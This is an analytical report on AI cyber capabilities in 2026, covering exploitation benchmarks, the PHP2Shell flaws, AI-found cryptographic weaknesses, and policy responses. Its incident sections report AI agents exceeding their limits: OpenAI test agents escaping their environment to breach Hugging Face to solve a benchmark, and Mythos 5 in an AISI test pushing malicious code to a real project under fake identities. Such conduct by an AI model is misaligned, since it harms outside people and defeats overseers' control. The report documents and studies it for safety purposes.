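Epoch AI also adjusted scores where a perfect result was impossible. ExploitGym contains 898 real flaws in V8, the Linux operating system and other programs, but estimates that only 60–70% of them could let an attacker run code of their choice. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as full marks. If OpenAI used the same version of the test, GPT-6 Astra's later score of 42.4% would be about two-thirds of what was achievable.

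The review also explains why informed people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Some testers had an early internal version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners received a much stronger one. Several of the benchmarks first used for the comparison were also too easy for both models to reveal a difference, but newer, harder tests could reveal one.

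Mythos Preview was fairly clearly ahead of trend, since even the low end of the interval is a three-month lead, but the size of the lead is much less certain. Some of the scores, including the perfect SCONE-Bench result, came from the developers, although results from AISI's ranges and the academic benchmarks support the same conclusion.

Epoch AI had no good benchmark for finding flaws because the available tests either also measured exploitation or were too easy. It instead counted high- and critical-severity entries on the CVE list from 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. More entries were likely to follow because discoveries take time to reach the list.

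Partners also reported positive results. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model had not found any entirely new class of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks on a customer's systems) in under three weeks. Amazon Web Services said Mythos Preview was better than earlier models and had found room for improvement even in some of Amazon's best-tested code.

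But Project Glasswing gave organisations both a new model and up to $100 million in credits to run it, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added further money. If those organisations had spent as much on an older model, they might have found many of the same flaws. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the money, someone would have to run both models over the same code with the same budget.

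Epoch AI cites evidence that older models were already good at finding software flaws, including a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. That claim is weaker evidence than it appears, because recognising a flaw in a short piece of code can be far easier than finding it in a large program.

The other is curl, a widely used program for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited programs in the world. Its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview produced five reports. One identified a real, low-severity flaw, and the other four were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI takes this to mean that earlier models had already found what Mythos Preview would have found. It could also mean that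 curl has few flaws left for any tool to find, in which case the result is weak evidence of how the model would do on less carefully checked code.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation, and that its advantage in finding flaws probably comes from raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious. The two abilities are connected because a working exploit shows that the flaw is real.

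### The charge of exaggeration

Some security experts thought Anthropic had overstated its results. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Schneier also objected that software makers had patched almost none of the reported flaws, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic would not release the details.

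Epoch AI's evidence supports part of Schneier's complaint about finding flaws. The size of the improvement is unclear, though the press often presented it as settled. But the same evidence doesn't establish that there was no improvement, and the complaint doesn't address the much better evidence on exploitation.

The low patch rate is harder to interpret. Maintainers who suddenly receive hundreds of valid reports will take months to deal with them, so the rate would be low early on even if the findings were real. It would also be low if maintainers had looked at the reports and decided that many weren't worth fixing. Publishing how many reports maintainers had accepted, rejected and not yet read would do much to show which explanation is right, and would not help attackers.

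Anthropic has good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since coordinated disclosure requires it, but that reason no longer applies once a flaw is patched. If a large share of the spring's findings never appears in public records, Schneier's suspicion will look much more plausible.

Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on several benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that the version of Mythos Preview given to partners was considerably better at exploitation. It concluded that the Mythos models' abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that if the models were widely available, system owners would probably have to patch much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks.

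### The PHP emergency of October 2026

On 21 October, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, had been in the software for more than a decade. Security researchers had reported them after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web.

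The models seem to have helped mainly with exploitation. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had already found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, working with AI, built working exploits and told the PHP Foundation, which supports the language. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small group of maintainers had known of the problem for two years. Leaving such a bug alone is reasonable when time is short and experts agree that it is harmless. Other software projects have probably made many similar decisions, and better exploit-writing models give them all reason to revisit those decisions.

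Word of the PHP flaws got out before the fixes were ready. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that observers saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes were released, and that "mass activity" began shortly after the release. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

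Reports of what followed appear to conflict. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but that there were no reports of mass exploitation. On 30 October Whittaker wrote that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks, but Ferreira's headline of 4 November described the exploit as ravaging servers. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the difference between attempted and successful attacks. Attackers can try an exploit on millions of servers in a day, so security companies will record a great deal of activity even if few attempts work. The break-ins to the decoys prove that the exploit worked on at least some machines, but they don't show how many ordinary websites were compromised.

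On 23 October, The Hacker News (2026) reported another way to run code on a web server through PHP. It affected only unusual set-ups, and PHP's maintainers considered it an unlikely risk and issued no emergency fix. A month later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a further flaw that could reopen the original route under certain conditions.

By early December, Irei was asking whether the industry had overreacted. A quiet outcome alone doesn't settle the question, since it could follow from a small danger or from a good response to a large one. Large sites took precautions, and the maintainers had months to prepare, which may have mattered a good deal and which owners will not always get.

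### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. It relies on calculations that would take an attacker impossibly long, so a researcher who finds a shortcut has found a weakness. Unlike a mistake in a single piece of software such as PHP, a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm affects every product that uses the algorithm. Programmers have to replace the algorithm in each of those products because they can't patch the mathematics.

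AI companies had already published findings of this kind. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers had developed with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them for other cryptographers to check.

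On 2 December the NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some current cryptography. The agencies judged that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to withstand a future quantum computer. It also told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government does not approve, including some in wide use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

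The timing of the NSA's advice caused confusion because Anthropic had published unrelated research two days earlier on the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Anthropic had found no practical way to break them, but said it was somewhat less confident in their long-term strength. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the advice to that research, which would have been an odd reason to urge people to adopt the new standards faster.

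On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms, "currently in use", and was new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it and said that people generally should not worry about their bank accounts. Britain kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should switch by the end of 2030.

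In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also moved the switch of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish earlier. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that the US administration issued a statement the same day, after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

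Outsiders can't check these claims directly. The best public support for them is Whitehouse's confirmation, along with the cost of the companies' and governments' response. On 3 December, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quoted security experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. The claims and the experts' view can both be true, because a shortcut may make an attack much faster but still impractical.

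Even publication might not settle the matter at once. Anyone can test an attack that recovers a secret key within hours, but experts have to study the proof if the attack only slightly shortens a calculation that is still too long to run.

A day before the companies' statement, Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST, which sets the civilian cryptography standards, had published only one brief notice without technical details. As Soghoian understood it, those who knew more were sworn to secrecy, which left the public and policymakers with little information. Owners who don't know which algorithms are affected can't decide which systems to change first. But naming the algorithms would show every capable laboratory where to look, years before many owners finish switching.

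How long secrecy helps depends on how hard the discovery is to repeat. The companies have not said whether they found the same weakness. If they did, two laboratories reached it independently within months, and a third with a similar model could probably do so too. The companies noted that American labs are not the only ones doing research. This kind of finding is especially hard for the US and China to share, because a government that alone knows of a weakness in widely used cryptography may be able to use it for spying.

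### Do attackers or defenders gain?

The argument that AI favours attackers rests on cheaper attacks and slow repairs. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare. They expected AI to make sophisticated attacks cheaper and available to more people, and hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* carried a warning that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. These are forecasts, and many of the letter's signatories sell AI models or security products. Slow repair, however, has already been observed. Fewer than 1% of the April findings had full patches when Anthropic announced them, and attempts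 to exploit PHP began before a patch was available.

Defenders have a head start because they can use a restricted model months before most attackers have an equivalent. They also have the source code and can split the search among many teams. A program contains a limited number of flaws, so a thorough search should eventually leave few for attackers to find, as may already have happened with curl. The signatories of the August letter said that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

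How much the early start helps depends on how quickly maintainers can fix the flaws. A small team might receive 120 valid reports and be able to fix ten a month. If open-weight models caught up in the four to seven months that AISI estimated, the team would by then have fixed 40 to 70 flaws, leaving 50 to 80 for attackers to find. If models also helped write and test the patches, and the team could fix 20 a month, 0 to 40 would remain. Funding maintainers could therefore improve security as much as a better model for finding flaws.

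Better measurements would help. Of the fifteen or so benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, only one explicitly tests defence, by asking models to write rules that detect attacks. The evidence of rapid progress is mostly about attack, partly because testers have chosen to measure that.

On present evidence, who benefits will probably depend more on who runs the affected systems than on whether they are attackers or defenders. Companies that run their own cloud services, or update their customers' devices automatically, can protect users within days of discovering a flaw. Whitehouse estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and said that people with reputable services and automatic updates would get it without doing anything.

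Organisations with old equipment and few staff are likely to become more vulnerable to attack, at least for some years. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* urges organisations to get ready for a surge of fixes to address decades of neglected maintenance. On machines that nobody updates, each fix mainly helps attackers. Some machines can't be updated, and the NSA's December guidance tells operators to sort through that equipment now.

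## Recorded attacks and accidents

Much less is publicly known about attacks and accidents involving AI models than about the abilities the models have shown in tests and bug reports. The main account of an incident usually comes from the company whose model was involved.

Recorded incidents include attacks, in which people use a model against targets they have chosen, and accidents, in which a model acts against outsiders while working on a task that should never have involved them. A rule against misuse would not prevent accidents. The best-documented accidents of 2026 all happened during security tests.

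### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, which resulted in stolen information. At one technology company, the model searched internal databases, picked out proprietary material and sorted it by intelligence value. Anthropic also saw signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer-term use.

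Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as breaking into a network, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. At ten minutes for every four hours of the model's work, one operator could in theory supervise 24 intrusions at once. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security tools, so it mainly saved labour rather than gaining new techniques.

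The percentage measures activity, though, and five minutes choosing the right target may matter more than hours of scanning. The model was also unreliable. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though it is probably a smaller one now because models have improved so much since.

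Anthropic spent ten days investigating the extent of the campaign. It closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and the authorities, and improved its systems for detecting similar use.

The account has been criticised mainly because outsiders can check little of it. It names no victims, gives no exact number of successful intrusions, and leaves out the technical traces, such as network addresses, that security companies often publish so that others can search their own records for the same attacker. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic thinks the group was Chinese or worked for a state. Such omissions can be justified, since victims may want anonymity and published evidence can teach attackers what to hide. But they leave readers dependent on a company with a commercial interest in the subject, whose report ends by urging security teams to use AI for defence.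 On the other hand, Anthropic had little to gain from inventing a story in which its own product helped spies. The campaign probably happened much as Anthropic described it, but outsiders have to trust the company on the attribution and the 80–90% figure.

### French supermarkets and the claim about a Chinese model

In October 2026, attackers tampered with refrigeration systems in supermarkets across France and spoiled large amounts of food. China's Ministry of State Security wrote that the attack had affected hundreds of large stores and that losses could reach millions of euros, according to *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. On 9 November, French authorities accused Iran's Revolutionary Guard of the attack. On 12 November, a week before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said at the Heritage Foundation,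 an American think tank, that the attackers had turned off refrigerators in 150 stores, and added, "That was a Chinese model."

Bessent offered no public technical evidence for this, as Yin points out, so the public has only his statement to go on. A Chinese state newspaper has an obvious reason to stress that, and the US government may have evidence it can't release.

Both accusations could be true. Iranian officers could download a Chinese open-weight model as easily as anyone else, and its developer might never know. It is unclear how much a model would have helped. The Chinese ministry advised owners to use strong passwords, keep industrial controls off outside networks where possible and disable unnecessary remote access. If the attackers got in because these precautions were missing, a competent person could probably have done the same without AI.

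In September, Chen Yixin, who heads the same ministry, named two American models, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as risks to China's critical infrastructure. Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

### OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company did not know who was responsible and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

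OpenAI had been testing agents with reduced safeguards on the benchmark ExploitGym. The test environment was meant to keep them off the internet, but they escaped it and inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers. Nobody had told them to attack another company. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark. AISI had seen much milder cheating of this kind in its own tests.

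OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process data sets for Hugging Face's users. They gained administrator-level control of part of the company's infrastructure, collected passwords and access keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also changed a private repository and proposed the change for adoption, but it never reached a released product. During the same operation, they used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

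Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork among agents and had never planned to release. Some also came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already a commercial product but was running without its usual safeguards.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity that staff traced to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' activity brought down an internal service, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. The company made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company found evidence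 that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour.

Outsiders have confirmed more about this case than about any other described here. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company detected the intrusion itself and used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded events before it knew whose agents had broken in. When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings on 20 July, credentials that OpenAI had found among its agents' files matched some that Hugging Face knew an intruder had taken. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings, although OpenAI's side had hired it. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, reviewed the models' behaviour and planned a separate report. Hugging Face's logs are the strongest evidence, since the company had no reason to protect OpenAI.

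OpenAI stopped the benchmark, locked away the research model's weights and, on 25 July, ended all training and use of the model. It also tightened network limits and monitoring in its research systems. It said that its own customers' data and products were unaffected, and that the system-level safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' actions as unsafe. However, the model that harmed Hugging Face was not available to customers.

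### Claude Mythos 5 in the AISI test

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. The traffic came from an exercise in which AI agents were supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The exercise later led the institute to pause its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, across ten runs, that went beyond the task and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

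In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the change. It also sent messages and files to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

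In August, UK AISI found no resulting harm but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on people being alert. By October, its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) stated that the incident had caused no real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so Mythos 5 had not broken out of its test environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear impossible by legitimate means. The error does not fully explain the model's behaviour, because the model also went beyond the task in runs where it had the information it needed for the intended solution.

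Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. The 95% Wilson interval is about 11–35% for Mythos 5 and 0.5–15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are probably too narrow because the formula assumes independent runs. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

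Anthropic first said that the incident "underscores the need for a broader conversation" about testing agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, the company published a considerably blunter analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

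The model may have mistaken the maintainer for a fictional character in the exercise. Its notes called the people it was targeting "personas". AISI researchers tested this explanation by replaying the incident (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack, added that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access.

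When researchers added about four pieces of information, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When they added 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. This mismatch between answers and actions was greatest in Mythos 5 and depended partly on how the researchers worded the question.

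These replays were unavoidably simulations, and a model that correctly suspected this might have behaved differently towards a real person. The original incident partly avoids this problem because the maintainer was real. But it was a single run, and AISI said in August that it couldn't be certain when the model understood that its actions had real effects.

Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think this recognition may explain part of the improvement. To the extent that it does, the good results are weaker evidence of how the model would behave in ordinary work.

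The basic facts of the incident are fairly well established. AISI disclosed a failure in its own testing, GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its rules, and Anthropic separately analysed the unredacted records. AISI has also been sharing the records with METR for an independent review.

### What nobody counted

Case reports can show that something is possible, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. Nobody knows how many attacks involve a model, or how many long agent runs end without incident. The rate of 9 runs in 43 comes from one difficult task with internet access on and filters off, so multiplying it by the number of agents in ordinary use would not give a meaningful estimate.

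Even a company with complete records can miss an incident. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found these cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's runs). It had overlooked a set of transcripts, and in August it found a fourth case, dating from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, and the company found no other case as serious.

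That result is reassuring for Anthropic's tests, although it depends on Claude recognising misconduct by Claude. However, the January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. AISI also checked its past work by scanning around 40,000 older transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Meta has disclosed that one of its models exploited a vulnerability at another company after a testing error gave the model internet access. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's founding chief executive, told Scientific American that these incidents had different causes but shared one failure: "they weren't being monitored".

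Anthropic can search its customers' requests, but developers of open-weight models have no such records for downloaded copies. The public record therefore probably gives too much weight to closed American models and too little to open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. A developer may have published no incidents because there were none, because it has no logs, or because it does not want to embarrass itself. If the US and Chinese governments treated the number of reported incidents as a measure of danger, they would penalise the developers that search hardest and publish most.

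Trends in reports are hard to interpret for the same reason. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* says that an AISI-funded study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience documented nearly 700 cases of AI agents acting against users' orders and a five-fold rise in reported misbehaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. If the number of people using agents had tripled over those months, and the share of incidents that people reported had risen from 6% to 10%, reports would have risen five-fold even with each agent misbehaving as often as before. The real rate may well have risen, but the reports alone can't establish that.

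Group counts in misuse reports are also an unreliable measure of growth in computer attacks. A catalogue of malicious software lists 37 group labels for Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, compared with one group in the report on the espionage campaign. Part of the difference may arise because a company that looks harder will find more groups, and because misuse includes more than computer attacks.

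Reports of attacks also don't show whether the attackers would have succeeded without AI. GTG-1002 was well funded and used common tools, and state-backed spies were breaking into companies long before language models existed. Without the model, the group might have reached the same handful of victims with more staff, or had time for only five targets instead of 30. Finding out would require comparing the campaign with similar ones the group ran without AI, but Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service. AI very likely made the campaign cheaper and faster, but nobody knows how many of the intrusions it made possible.

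### Attribution

Attribution means working out who carried out an attack and on whose behalf. Investigators compare the attacker's tools, network addresses, working hours and language with those seen in earlier attacks. None of these clues is conclusive, since attackers can rent servers abroad, copy another group's methods or leave false traces. AI may weaken several of these clues further, because an agent can work at any hour and write in any major language. If many groups use the same model with the same public tools, their attacks may also look alike. In the opinion article *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

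A closed model can make attacks easier to attribute, because its developer holds account details and a record of requests. Anthropic used these records to follow GTG-1002 across many targets at once. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no such record with the developer. Investigators may then struggle even to identify the model, which is one reason to want evidence for Bessent's claim about the French supermarkets.

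The party responsible for an accident may not know that it is responsible. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether its data was affected. Connecting the intrusion to OpenAI's agents took another three days and required private records from both companies. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company with no working contact at OpenAI, China's government could easily have mistaken the intrusion for an American attack. The incident channel that the two governments agreed in September could help in such a case, but only if the responsible side realised that its model had caused the incident and was willing to admit it.

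An agreement between states also has to define what each state is responsible for. If governments were responsible for attacks using their companies' models, Washington would be responsible for the 2025 campaign, which used an American model but which Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Beijing would be responsible for the French case, which France attributes to Iran, if Bessent is right that the model was Chinese. A rule based on who ordered the attack would avoid this result, but it would require evidence that victims often lack and governments rarely publish. It would also exclude accidents like the one at Hugging Face, which nobody ordered.

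## Why governments treat this as national security

In 2026 the United States and China each gave much of the responsibility for AI's cybersecurity risks to officials who watch foreign enemies. Police usually deal with computer crime, and software makers usually deal with flaws in their own products. The director of the NSA now decides which American models are dangerous enough for special treatment, and the head of China's spy ministry has named American models as a risk to critical infrastructure. Such acts are better evidence of a government's fears than speeches, because governments have to give something up to take them.

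### Testing the argument

The argument goes roughly like this. Essential services run common software, so one flaw can expose many of them at once. A skilled attacker can work on only a few targets at a time, but an operator can run as many copies of a model as the available computers allow. Criminals can then do what only states could do before. The flaws that states secretly keep for spying also become less valuable once other people's models can find them. And rivals will want to steal the strongest model.

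Services that rely on the same software can fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries, with no attacker involved. Sceptics can reply that running the same program doesn't mean being open to the same attack, because owners configure their systems differently, and that the PHP flaws of October did not bring down essential services. One patch can also protect everyone who installs it promptly. The danger is greatest for services that share software and patch slowly.

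Running many copies of a model is cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range cost $168, so $100,000 would pay for nearly 600 runs. But copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so 600 copies are much less useful than 600 different experts. Hundreds of simultaneous intrusions are also easier to notice than one, particularly for a company that runs a closed model. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got into only a handful of its 30 or so targets.

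The evidence that criminals could now have state-level skills is much stronger than the evidence that they have used them. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, but Anthropic blamed a state for the 2025 campaign, and France blamed a state for the supermarket attack. Criminals who earn a good living from stolen passwords may see no need for zero-days. States also have advantages that a model doesn't supply, such as informants and protection from arrest. The evidence could change quickly, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for only a few weeks by early December.

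Secret flaws lose their value faster when other people find the same ones more often. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. Using a different set of flaws, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated 15–20% in *Taking Stock* (2017). If others find a share r of secret flaws each year, the chance that a given flaw is still secret after t years is (1 − r)^t. After five years, that chance is about 75% at RAND's rate and 44% at a rate of 15%. If AI models raised the rate to 50%, the chance would be about 3%.

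Both estimates are nearly a decade old, and the rate has probably risen. OpenAI's and Anthropic's separate discoveries in cryptography suggest this, though the companies may not have found the same weaknesses. But a thorough search can remove the flaws that models find easily, as may have happened with curl, and leave the ones they rarely find. If an agency's secret flaws are ones that models rarely find, it would lose less than the argument assumes.

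Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The current dispute, however, is mostly about copying models' answers, not stealing their weights. A stolen model loses its value quickly, since open-weight models trail closed ones by only about half a year. But an intelligence agency could still gain a lot from using a model for half a year against software whose makers haven't prepared for it.

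Governments can't wait for proof of every step, because that proof might be a serious attack. But that reasoning could justify almost any control, so it matters which controls they chose.

### The June order and the secret framework

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is partly about defence. It gave federal agencies 30 days to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The Treasury had the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators would voluntarily coordinate how they find flaws and distribute patches. The Attorney General was to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These measures fit a fear that attackers will reach poorly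 defended operators through widely used software.

The rest of the order concerns models that developers have not yet released. Agencies had 60 days to create a classified benchmark of cyber ability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public launch may come later still. Under the order, none of this authorises a mandatory licence.

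Officials finished the framework for this voluntary scheme but have not published it. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the records, and on 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 of them, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of those records, which includes a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

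There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer who knew them could train a model to score below the threshold, and an adversary could learn what worries the NSA. The case for keeping the general rules secret is weaker. The NSA's role in the scheme may also grow. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency wanted access to every model, though its deputy director would not name the companies taking part.

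A separate fear is that the US government depends too much on its suppliers. The White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security on 5 June, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets it as an attempt to limit AI companies' freedom to interrupt, degrade or alter services that national security missions rely on. The administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models since February, when the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

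### The export-control order on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos or Fable models. The rule also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

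*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials therefore feared that a foreign spy agency would use an American model through an account. Mayer Brown thinks this fear had some factual basis, but that there was no precedent for responding with a licence requirement that applied to every foreigner.

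The department had also never treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. Industry had long relied on its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the law.

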